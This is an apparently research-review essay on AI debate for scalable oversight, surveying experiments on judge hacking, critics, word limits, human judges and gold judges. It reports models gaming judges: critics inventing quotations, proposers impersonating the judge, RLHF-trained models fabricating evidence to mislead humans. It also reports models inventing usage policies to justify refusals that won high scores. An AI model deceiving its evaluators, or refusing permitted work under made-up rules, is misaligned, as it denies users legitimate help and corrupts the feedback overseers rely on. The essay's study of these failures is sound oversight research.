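With a rebuttal, accuracy under the weak judge came close to accuracy under the normal judge with only a critique. The weak judge's verdicts were worse from the start but deteriorated at about the same rate as the normal judge's. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this rate may matter more for maintaining accuracy than the verdicts' initial quality, though worse verdicts do slow learning. In preliminary runs under the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

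This is the best evidence so far for including a rebuttal. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from one without training, but they warned that little could be inferred from this result about its value during training. But in the transcripts with the weak judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer answered in its rebuttal with capital letters and accusations. The extra turn may have helped partly by countering the critic's tricks, and a rebuttal might help less against a critic that used fewer of them.

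It is also unclear why the weaker judge was easier to hack. Kenton and colleagues say hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, but their change weakened the judge both in absolute terms and relative to the policy. Wang (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training small models without a critic on school mathematics problems, using 12 combinations of policy and frozen judge.

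Policies generally fooled judges less when the judges had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training. The judge's advantage over the policy was a poorer predictor. One policy, trained against a judge about six times its size, took about 17 steps to learn to get the judge to accept 30% of the wrong answers it would initially have rejected. Another policy took about 45 steps to reach that level against a judge that was only about five times its size but was better in absolute terms.

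This suggests that a judge's own quality matters more than how it compares with the policy, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the two effects statistically, and only one used a judge smaller than the policy. If the pattern holds for larger models, a judge would not have to match the policy to remain useful for oversight.

### Why tricks spread more easily than mathematics

When the experimenters trained on a random fifth of the problems, the baseline's training reward climbed faster, and its accuracy on the validation problems was worse than with the full dataset. This is partly to be expected, since each problem came up five times as often.

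More surprisingly, the smaller dataset hurt RLVR more than it hurt the baseline's ability to persuade the judge. Under RLVR, a large gap opened between training and validation rewards. The gap stayed small in the baseline, so what the proposer had learned about persuading the judge also worked on new problems. Kenton and colleagues infer that persuading a judge generalizes more easily than solving problems correctly. A proposer can exploit the same flaw in a judge on every question, whereas much of the mathematics is specific to each problem. They worry that a few hackable problems in a training set could therefore affect a model's behaviour on all problems.

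*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tests this idea in more detail, with 814 training runs on short factual questions that models could answer or say they didn't know. When a judge wrongly rewarded a particular answer, the model memorized it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. But when the grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

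Errors about a whole category of question also spread to new questions. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct answers about capitals of former states in the training set, and the model then refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this kind whose answers it had known. So the worry about a few bad examples seems justified, provided they share a feature the model can recognize. Impersonating the judge is a feature of how a solution is written, so the model can do it on any problem, which would explain how it came to appear in nearly all solutions.

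### Alternatives that did worse

The experimenters also tried to protect the judge without a critic. In one version the judge saw two solutions to the same problem and picked the better one, in the hope that a correct solution would make a wrong one easier to spot. The proposer hacked this judge faster than in the ordinary baseline. The judge chose partly on qualities other than correctness, and often it had to, because both solutions were right or both were wrong. If 70% of solutions are right, this happens at least 58% of the time, and the whole reward then depends on something other than the final answer.

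In another version, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps so the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that meeting the format took up capacity the model would otherwise have used on the mathematics.

Preliminary debates in which the judge could declare a draw did no better than the baseline, and neither did debates with a frozen critic, one that wasn't trained. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. If so, Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, in which stronger selection of critiques made little difference, left out an important part of how debate works. But the evidence for Kenton and colleagues' conclusion is still thin, because the frozen critics were models accessed through an API and may have differed from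 the trained critic in other ways. A better comparison would use a frozen copy of the starting policy as the critic.

### The word limit

In all the successful debates, the critic could write no more than 50, 100 or 150 words, though it could reason privately without limit. In preliminary runs with no word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate, apparently because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the post.

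A collapse in accuracy is worse than one might expect, since a critic that wins every debate should stop the proposer's progress without reversing it. In the earlier training runs on open models, accuracy kept rising while the critic misled the judge. Accuracy may have fallen here because the few solutions that survived were worse than average, or because training the critic damaged the proposer, which used the same weights. Kenton and colleagues mention that the two roles could interfere with each other, but they do not have a full explanation of these dynamics.

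The result depends on a word limit, which may weaken it as evidence for debate. Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic has a built-in advantage, because it sees the solution before deciding how to attack it, while the proposer must prepare for any attack. A limit helps balance the game. They also see some benefit in favouring the critic, because the proposer then needs an exceptionally convincing solution to win. They accept a critic that exaggerates, as long as the proposer learns to give correct answers.

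On the other hand, Irving and colleagues hoped that honest answers would win when both sides played as well as they could, but here giving the critic more freedom to play well ruined the training. The limit works because it blocks one weakness of this judge, its preference for length, and a more capable critic might need only 100 words to exploit another. The weaker judge accepted invented quotations that fit well within the limit. At 150 words the critic was already more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game, although accuracy held up.

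A word limit may also do the most harm where debate should be most useful. Explaining a subtle mistake in a long proof can take more than 150 words, and without the explanation the judge will probably accept the proof. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but they think that with current models and protocols, debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless the designer restricts the players.

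A developer could tell without an answer key that some limit was necessary, because a critic that wins nearly every debate is easy to spot. It would be much harder to know whether a balanced win rate came from good arguments on both sides or from equally effective tricks. Restricting the text can't be the only reason for debate's success, since the numbered-step format also restricted what the proposer could write and made the results worse. The experiment is fairly good evidence that a restrained critic protects a judge better than no critic does, but much weaker evidence that ever stronger competition leads to the truth.

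### A critic rewarded for the truth

The critic's reward levelled off early in the main runs. To see whether it could have done better, the researchers froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time using the answer key. In one run they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. In another they rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, whether by defending or attacking the solution, and it improved, but slowly.

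So the critic could learn to recognize many wrong answers, but had trouble persuading the judge that they were wrong. Elasky and colleagues had found that a critic helps only if it can classify answers better than the judge can alone, but these runs suggest that better classification may not be enough. Kenton and colleagues think the judge's verdicts may be too noisy to learn from, or too hard to change.

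The debate rules may also be partly responsible. The judge had to rule on the final answer, and a faulty derivation can still end in the right number, so finding an error in the reasoning was not enough to decide the ruling. After accepting a valid criticism, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. In the theory of debate, the judge only has to check one small step, which is much easier. A task that requires a valid proof as well as the right answer would be closer to the theory, but an automatic answer key couldn't grade the reasoning.

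### How firm is the two-point gain?

Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats every answer as independent, when repeated answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. The reported intervals imply about 9,600 answers for the baseline and 6,600 for debate. If those answers contained only a quarter as much independent information, the difference would shrink from about 3.0 standard errors to 1.5, and the probability would fall to about 93%.

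The way they located the peaks may also favour debate. They used the best stretch of three measurements in each run, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually partly due to luck. A long plateau gives more chances for a lucky stretch than a brief peak does.

As a rough illustration, the best stretch of each debate run contains about 1,650 answers, which gives a random error of about 1.1 points. Picking the best of ten independent stretches of that size would overstate the true accuracy by about 1.6 points on average. The best stretch of each baseline run contains about 3,200 answers, and picking the best of three would overstate accuracy by about 0.7 points. The difference of 0.9 points means that nearly half of the two-point gain could be luck. The real bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring stretches are likely to share problems and so have similar errors.

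The small number of training runs is a more basic limitation. The baseline had three runs, with different random seeds. Debate had four, three with different word limits and one with a different critic prompt. Kenton and colleagues pooled these four after checking that they behaved alike. RLVR had only one run. Even if the other two peaks were known exactly, debate's share of the gap could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds, depending on where RLVR's true peak lies within its 95% interval.

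This casts little doubt on the difference in shape, which doesn't depend on a couple of percentage points. But the curves lack a common measure of optimization pressure. Kenton and colleagues plot everything against training steps and don't report KL divergence. Wang recorded both for one pair of judges. The better judge lasted 2.6 times as long in steps and 2.3 times as long in KL divergence, so the two measures nearly agreed, but those runs all used the same learning rate. Plotting the curves against KL divergence would show whether the debate proposer had moved as far from its starting point as the baseline had when the baseline's accuracy began to fall.

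## Human judges and tasks without an answer key

Researchers have mostly trained debaters against language models, on questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues trained theirs on mathematics but hope to use debate on "fuzzy" tasks. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) defines these as tasks without clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It argues that AI alignment research involves many of them.

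No published experiment appears to have raised the optimization pressure on debaters in steps and measured human judges' accuracy at each step. Khan and colleagues came closest, with human judges and debaters of three strengths, but they had selected the arguments for their effect on a language model. In the other evidence, people judged either untrained debaters or a trained model with no opponent.

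### People who start with the wrong answer

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments in five experiments for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The false statement was that the government had funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

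Each participant chose a statement, read three rounds of debate and chose again. The consultancy experiment used a single copy of the model, which participants could question. The main comparison uses 172 of the 507 participants. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

| | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 19 | 4 |
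| Consultancy (80 people) | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 16 | 18 |

Consultancy corrected 41% of the people who started out wrong, slightly more than debate's 35%. But it misled 44% of those who started out right, compared with 11% in debate. The opponent therefore helped mainly by stopping people from abandoning correct answers. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

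The improvement under debate is statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly above chance. With 92 people, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 68%. The group also started below 50%, so even people who changed their minds at random would have raised its accuracy. But random switching can't easily explain the whole result, because it would have produced about 13 or 14 corrections among the 23 people who switched, and there were 19.

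Language models gave much less consistent results as judges of the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew most of these facts already. A curve measured with a model as judge may therefore predict human judgments poorly.

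### One point on the curve

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% after. A Goodhart curve would show how accuracy after reading a debate changes as the debaters get stronger. Carro and colleagues used one debater model, and neither trained it to win nor selected its most convincing arguments, so their result is a single point near the start of the curve. Accuracy might rise from there, as it did for Khan and colleagues, or fall once debaters learn what sways people.

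Testing more levels of pressure would take many more participants. If accuracy is around 60% and each person judges one debate, an experimenter needs about 1,500 people at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of five percentage points. Detecting a ten-point change takes about 380 people per level.

Training directly on human verdicts would be harder still. Wells and colleagues used 512 debates per step in their runs on open models, so 100 steps would take 51,200 verdicts. At five minutes each, that is about 4,300 hours of reading, which would cost around £72,000 at the hourly rate Carro and colleagues paid for judging debates. A large AI company could afford this, but the training would have to wait for people to read each batch.

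### A trained persuader without an opponent

A cheaper approach is to train a model against an imitation of human judgement and then test it on people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did this with a single model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Wen and colleagues trained a model to choose between two answers to reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY and argue for its choice. They used one of two reward models. One was trained on human verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other on the preferences of people using Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models. For a separate programming task, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. They instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with two or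 three simple tests.

They then showed people 250 questions from each task, with answers from before or after training. The 35 readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. The ten programming students had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Human error before | Human error after | Rise in wrong answers accepted (points) |
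|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% | 24.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% | 18.3 |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The model's own accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, people's judgments ended up less accurate than random guessing.

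In that case the error rate rose by 15.6 points, much more than approval did. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, people must have accepted more wrong answers (an increase equal to about 10.8% of all answers) and fewer correct ones (a decrease equal to about 4.8%). So they became worse at recognizing both good and bad answers. In programming, almost all of the increase in errors came from accepting more bad programs.

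The trained reading model invented evidence or quoted selectively, and built consistent arguments for false answers. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed its evaluators' tests but failed others. People also became more confident in their wrong approvals. A developer could train only on confident verdicts, since accuracy in Carro and colleagues' data was 74% among judgments made with at least 75% confidence, compared with 61% overall. But the rise in confidence in wrong approvals suggests that a model might learn to make judges confident even when they are wrong.

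The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the reward was based only on easy tests, like those the evaluators tended to run. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying, since that reward came from ordinary preference data and training on it still led the model to mislead these readers. However, the three-minute limit probably made them easier to fool, because the average passage has about 5,000 tokens and most people could read only about a fifth of it in that time.

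An opponent could have pointed the readers to the missing evidence, but Wen and colleagues did not test that. They also measured people's accuracy only before and after training, so the results don't show whether the harm grew steadily or appeared late.

The 2026 study of rhetorical tricks selected debates that had swayed AI judges and found that the tricks also swayed people. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had AI systems debate claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people already hold strong views. This addressed a limitation that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had acknowledged in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, where the judges began without strong opinions. None of these studies combines human judges with two debaters under increasing training pressure.

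### Systematic errors and juries

Asking more people reduces random errors, but not necessarily systematic ones. According to Carro and colleagues, the theoretical paper *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and argues that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

In a recursive debate, such as the prover-estimator game, the judge settles only one small claim. Suppose a human judge is wrong about 1% of such claims, but a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 200. On average, the judge will be wrong about two of them, and the debater needs only one. High average accuracy therefore offers little protection against a debater who can choose which claim is judged.

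Simple arithmetic shows what a jury can and can't do. If three jurors are each right with probability p and make independent errors, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.6, a majority of three jurors is right 65% of the time, five points more often than a single juror. But if a debater has found an argument that misleads most people, p might fall to 0.4, and the majority would then be right only 35% of the time. With seven jurors, it would be right 29% of the time. Adding jurors lowers accuracy once the typical juror is more likely to be wrong than right. A diverse jury could help by making it harder to find one argument that misleads most of its members.

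After their experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted human judges of the same debate into 72 groups of three. The groups' majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence gave 65.3%. The majority-vote result is close to the 61.3% expected if individuals are right 57.6% of the time and their errors are independent. In a separate experiment, people discussed the debate with each other after reading it, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

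Panels of language models gained little from voting, and seven judges were not significantly better than three. Discussion helped only when a panel contained different models with different personas, raising the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%. When every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer. In panels of three, a lone judge with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Requiring consensus lowered accuracy.

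The experimenters had instructed some of these models to hold false beliefs, so those models may have been stubborn partly because they were following instructions. The jury results are also averages over fixed statements, as Carro and colleagues point out. Training against a jury would encourage debaters to search for claims that most jurors would get wrong, but these debaters had no chance to do so.

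*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes five weaknesses in human supervision, including bias, limited attention and a lack of the expertise needed to check an answer. Even a diverse jury would have the last weakness if none of its members had the relevant expertise.

Changing the rules of the debate might help where adding jurors would not. The UK AI Security Institute's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses design choices that could partly reduce the harm from such errors, including when to consult a person and whether to use counterarguments. Earlier experiments with human debaters also suggest that the format matters. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* reports that in free-text debates about physics problems, the dishonest debater could often avoid giving precise answers and steer the discussion away from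 weak points, so the experimenters tried more structured formats. Free-form debate remains common in experiments with language models, and Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine its limits in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### A stronger model in place of the answer key

When an open-ended task has no answer key, researchers usually score answers with a stronger model that does not provide the reward, like the gold model that Gao and colleagues used. For debate, a strong judge could score the proposer's answers while a weaker judge provided the reward.

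Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show that this can be both useful and misleading. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. It scored responses to a wide range of instructions from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring, while others gave only a score. The team then trained three small chat models against the Qwen3 judges for up to 1,200 steps.

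Training with judges that gave only a score produced the familiar Goodhart curve, in which the gold score eventually falls. Training with judges that reasoned led to a very high gold score, which stayed high on new instructions. The two kinds of judge had differed much less in how well they agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses. Without a gold judge, the experimenters would have missed how differently the two kinds performed as training rewards.

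But when Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring responses, they found that the models had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. The gold judge gave these responses high marks, even though the experimenters had added an instruction against attempts to manipulate the score.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. When GPT-4.1 judged creative writing for Arena-Hard, a popular chatbot test, it preferred the output of a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This placed the Llama model above much stronger ones, including o4-mini. Both judges that the trick fooled came from OpenAI, so judges from other developers might have been harder to fool.

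The invented figures below show how a gold judge of this kind can hide a fall in accuracy. The judge accepts 90% of correct answers throughout, but the model learns a trick during training that makes its wrong answers more convincing.

| | Answers that are correct | Wrong answers the gold judge accepts | Gold judge's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 58% |
| After training | 40% | 60% | 72% |

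The gold score would rise by 14 points while true accuracy fell by 20, and the experimenter could not use the plot to distinguish this from real progress.

The way the smaller judges learned may have made the problem worse. Liu and colleagues found that the reasoning judges worked well only if they had trained on the gold judge's reasoning, which could have given them the same blind spots. Raychev and colleagues had found the opposite ranking with a gold judge that gave only verdicts. In both studies, the training judges that worked like the gold judge did better. The gold score may therefore partly measure how closely a training judge resembles the gold judge, and a gold judge from a different model family would be a better test.

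Gold scores could also come from people with more time, like the untimed readers behind QuALITY's answer key. Specialists could spend days checking answers that the training judge had assessed in minutes. This would be too slow for training but feasible for a few hundred answers at each of several checkpoints. The specialists would catch errors the judge made through haste, but they could miss errors that they would make too.

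## Where the experiments agree and differ, and what a decisive one would need

In most of the experiments, a model optimized alone against a frozen judge ends up more convincing than accurate, and a critic helps. The results differ on whether the judge stays reliable while the critic is also learning, and on whether training the critic helps at all. The table lists the design differences that might explain these conflicting results.

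| Experiment | Judge's weakness | Optimizer | Horizontal axis | Gold measure | Who hacked the judge | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | Can't see the story | Best-of-N, rewriting | Elo rating | Judge accuracy | Single player | Rises with debate, falls without |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Can't see the story | Modified DPO | Win rate | Judge accuracy | Possibly the single player | Rises with debate, no trend without |
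| Arcadia Alignment | Smaller model | Best-of-N | Win rate as N grows | Proposer accuracy | Mainly the single player | Mostly rises with a critic, falls on code without |
| Image game, frozen judge | Sees 4 of 36 cells | Exact search | Share of moves kept | Proposer accuracy | Single player | Nearly flat with debate, falls without |
| Runs on open models | Smaller model | Reinforcement learning | Training steps | Proposer accuracy | Critic | Rises in every run |
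| Kenton and colleagues | Smaller model | Reinforcement learning | Training steps | Proposer accuracy | Single player, or a critic with no word limit | Plateau with debate, peak and fall without |
| Guan and Hou | Tiny estimator, noisy checker | Reinforcement learning | Iterations | Calibration | Nobody, clearly | Flat |
| Carro and colleagues | People outside their expertise | None | None | Human accuracy | Nobody trained to | A single point |

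The horizontal axes have no common unit, so nobody can lay these curves over one another.

### Possible explanations for the disagreements

Kenton and colleagues point to saturation, since the model in the open-model runs had nearly mastered its problems before training began. Saturation leaves a critic fewer verdicts to win honestly. If the proposer is right 90% of the time, a critic that wins only against wrong answers gets 10% of the verdicts, and it can win the other 90% only by misleading the judge. If the proposer is right 60% of the time, an honest critic can win 40%.

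So saturation probably did make hacking more attractive in the open-model runs. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the critic in the DeepMind experiments also took over when it had no word limit, on problems the proposer often got wrong. Debate also doesn't always help when there is room for improvement. On the colour photographs in the image game, full-pressure debate did no better than random evidence, although a classifier that saw the whole image was right 71% of the time.

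Whether the experimenter assigns the answers seems to affect who hacks the judge. In an assigned-answer debate, both players have the same job, so if the judge likes confident or angry language, both can use it and the effects should largely cancel. In an open-proposal debate with a fixed critic, the judge answers yes or no, and anything that makes the judge more inclined to say no helps only the critic.

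It is less clear that assigned answers explain the rising curves in the first two rows. The judges in those experiments couldn't see the story, and stronger debaters made little difference when researchers repeated the comparison in 2024 without a hidden text. As far as we know, nobody has compared assigned and chosen answers on the same task while increasing the pressure.

Limits on the critic look like a better explanation for the difference between the two large reinforcement learning experiments. DeepMind's critic could write at most 150 words. In the open-model runs, each turn could be up to 768 tokens, or about 550 words. The critic also spoke twice in the four-turn version, where the judge deteriorated most. Repeating the open-model runs with a 100-word limit would be an easy way to test this. If the judge then stayed reliable, much of the disagreement between the experiments would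 disappear.

The last candidate in this group is the judge. When the experimenters in the image game trained the judge on the players' own moves, the single player caught up with debate. Similarly, debate and the baseline became hard to tell apart when the open-model runs used a stronger judge. In the DeepMind runs, a rebuttal helped only after the experimenters had weakened the judge. These results suggest that a critic helps less when the judge has fewer flaws. However, debate does not help the weakest judges most.

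### When a judge can use a critic

Elasky and colleagues studied which judges benefit from a critic, using untrained models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The critic could agree with the proposer. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. For example, on the logic puzzles, a judge that accepted every answer from Claude Opus 4.6 would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

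Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points over a proposer arguing alone in three of five debater-judge pairings, and had no measurable effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better at classifying solutions than the judge was when shown only the solution. It was not enough for a model to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, since that was true in all five pairings.

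The judge's behaviour mattered as well. In the three successful pairings, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves. In the other two, they did so much less once a critic had spoken. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict as judge, it had checked the solution 67–82% of the time without a critic but only 16–31% of the time with one, when it mostly summarized what each side had said. Debate therefore seems to work only when the judge is weak enough to need the critic but can still check what the critic says.

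In a later update, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics and reported gains in five of eight pairings. A reader objected that macro-F1 can favour debate merely because the judge accepts fewer answers. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with Youden's J, the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, and all five gains remained significant.

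The choice of baseline matters more. The baseline for debate was a proposer that writes a solution and then argues for it at length, and those extra speeches often made the judge worse. In reinforcement learning, the single-player judge usually sees only the solution. Compared with that solution-only baseline, full debate improved the score by 5 to 19 points in four of the eight pairings. In the other four, the change ranged from 5 points worse to 1 point better. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate scored 0.746, the arguing proposer 0.682 and the solution alone 0.750.

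These results are also hard to apply to training. The successful judges scored within 3 points of the critic, which suggests that they mostly adopted its assessment, and they did badly when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong (though the critic probably goes wrong on harder questions). Following the critic is fine as long as its critiques match its own assessment. Once training rewards it for every rejection, it will object to everything, and the judge will learn nothing from the fact that it objected. Only a judge that checks the content of the objections will then benefit from them.

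Checking can also go wrong. In one experiment, two copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model debated questions about invented continents, with one copy defending a false answer. The judge couldn't see the description of the continent that the debaters had, but it could ask another model that could see it a few yes-or-no questions. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

| Questions allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
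|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| 8-billion-parameter judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not run |

A little fact-checking made both judges worse. The larger judge usually went wrong by checking something the honest debater had said and getting a misleading "no". In one case it asked whether the text said a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The text recorded the payment and mentioned no dispute, so the right reply was "not addressed". The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and took this as a reason to believe the rest.

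Each figure comes from 318 debates, except the one for twenty questions, which comes from only 39. We can't tell from so few whether twenty questions are better than five, because a judge that fails 5.3% of the time would have no failures in 39 debates about one time in eight. The results for one and two questions are more reliable, at least for the larger judge. These debaters were not trained, and a trained one could learn to add true but irrelevant statements to its speeches for the judge to verify, so a fact-checker can give debaters something new to exploit.

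### Why a static critic was enough in one experiment and useless in another

Arcadia Alignment found that optimizing the critic by best-of-N made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy. But in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a frozen critic was no better than no critic.

The proposer can't adapt under best-of-N, which is probably part of the answer. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together act as one larger frozen judge with its own blind spots. If some way of writing a wrong solution gets past both of them, and the starting model writes this way once in a thousand attempts, best-of-10 will encounter it on about 1% of questions. Such solutions can therefore lower accuracy by at most about one point.

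If reinforcement learning raises the odds of this style by 10% at each step, the style appears in about 10% of solutions after 50 steps and 93% after 100. Wu and colleagues saw something like this with code, where the generator learned to get past a critic whose training had stopped. A critic that keeps training could learn to detect the trick and flag it.

The two static critics may also have behaved very differently. Arcadia Alignment's was forbidden to concede, while DeepMind's, if it used the default prompt, would have kept conceding throughout, sometimes to wrong solutions. The figures from Elasky and colleagues suggest that a mistaken endorsement can do a lot of damage, which could explain why a static critic was sometimes worse than none. If so, part of what the trained critic learned was to stop agreeing, which a different prompt could have achieved without training.

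Finally, Arcadia Alignment's averaging over 50 critiques could make a static critic with hit-and-miss objections look better than it would in training.

I suspect adaptation matters most over a long training run, but the other two explanations are easier to test. An experimenter could train a proposer against a frozen critic that never concedes, and then against an average of several such critiques. If either worked as well as a trained critic, the case for competitive training would be much weaker.

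### Random errors and errors a model can learn to cause

Some recent evidence suggests that none of this matters much, because training works even with a poor judge. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to answer medical, legal and financial questions. A judge model marked each answer against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and the weighted total was the reward. They tried twelve judges and used three frontier models to score the results.

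Cheap judges worked well for training. Grading with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, cost about 99% less than grading with the frontier models, and the policies trained with it scored on average one point below the best. Judges that agreed more with the frontier models were not reliably better for training. But training with the weakest judge left the smallest policy well below its starting score.

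On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 against the frontier models, but training with them as judges gave very different results. Training with Gemma gave one of the best policies. Training with Qwen3 8B, the same model as the largest policy, gave scores below those of the untrained model. Plesner and colleagues don't identify the cause. They measured agreement on a fixed set of answers and did not track the judges' errors as the policies changed.

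A likely reason for such a difference is that some errors can be learned and others can't. If a judge's errors are random, the expected reward for an answer is

expected reward = b + J × (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not)

where b is the chance of accepting a wrong answer. The only way for a policy to earn more is to be correct more often, however noisy the judge. If the judge also likes some feature of the writing, there is another term:

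expected reward = b + J × (1 if correct, 0 if not) + bonus for the feature

The policy will now learn the feature as well, and faster than it learns the subject if the feature is easier to produce. The main harm is that the bonus tends to reduce J, because acceptance can't go above 100%. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the feature raises these figures to 95% and 85%. Once every answer has the feature, J has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, and the incentive to be correct is a fifth of what it was. Accuracy may then level off, and it will fall if the policy can produce the feature more easily by leaving out some of the real work.

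Judge errors may also matter less with rubrics than in debates. The medical rubrics had about twelve criteria per question. If the judge made independent errors on equally weighted criteria, averaging over twelve would shrink the noise by a factor of about 3.5. A debate usually ends in a verdict on one claim, and repeated votes reduce only the part of the error that changes from vote to vote.

Before spending money on training, an experimenter can look for learnable errors, for example by training a simple classifier to predict the judge's mistakes from the text of the answers. If the classifier also predicts mistakes on new questions, a policy can probably learn to cause such mistakes. During training, it also helps to have the judge assess fresh answers from each checkpoint.

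### A design that could settle the question

The experiment needs problems that the model often gets wrong and whose answers are reliable. Such problems are hard to find. Elasky and colleagues gave up on several well-known datasets because their models had already mastered them or because too many of the machine-generated labels were wrong. A few per cent of bad labels can easily distort a two-point difference between methods.

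Nobody running the training should see the labels for the final test, because labels can affect the result through the experimenter's choices as well as through the reward. Someone who tries several word limits and keeps the one with the highest accuracy has used the labels, even if the model was never trained on them. It would be better to make such choices on a separate set of problems and look at the final labels only after all the runs are over.

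The table gives the conditions I would include.

| Condition | Critic | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Single player | None | Find where accuracy peaks without debate |
| Single player, equal compute | None, but more reasoning and more judge votes | Rule out extra computation as the cause |
| Static critic | Starting model, told never to concede | Measure the value of criticism alone |
| Averaged static critics | Eight critiques of each solution | Separate noise from lack of learning |
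| Slow critic | One update for every four of the proposer's | Apply light pressure to the critic |
| Equal critic | One update for each of the proposer's | Reproduce ordinary self-play |
| Fast critic | Four updates for each of the proposer's | Apply heavy pressure to the critic |
| RLVR | None | Estimate the ceiling |

The experimenter should first show that the single player hacks the judge. If the player's accuracy keeps rising, debate has nothing to prevent, and the experiment needs a weaker judge or a longer run. The equal-compute condition also needs care, because its result may depend on the task. On programming problems, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second independent proposer instead of a critic, and debate still did better. But in Arcadia Alignment's study, longer thinking beat debate on Lean proofs.

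The proposer and critic should have separate weights, although this roughly doubles the memory required. If they share weights, training one changes the other, and the experimenter can't tell how much optimization pressure each is under. With separate weights, the experimenter can report KL divergence for each role by sampling outputs from the trained player and averaging the log of the ratio between each output's probability after training and its probability before. The critic's KL divergence should be measured on a fixed set of solutions.

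A decisive experiment would need at least three judges to test whether there is a range of useful judge strength. One judge should come from a different model family than the critic. Elasky and colleagues only paired critics with judges from the same family, and these may have shared blind spots.
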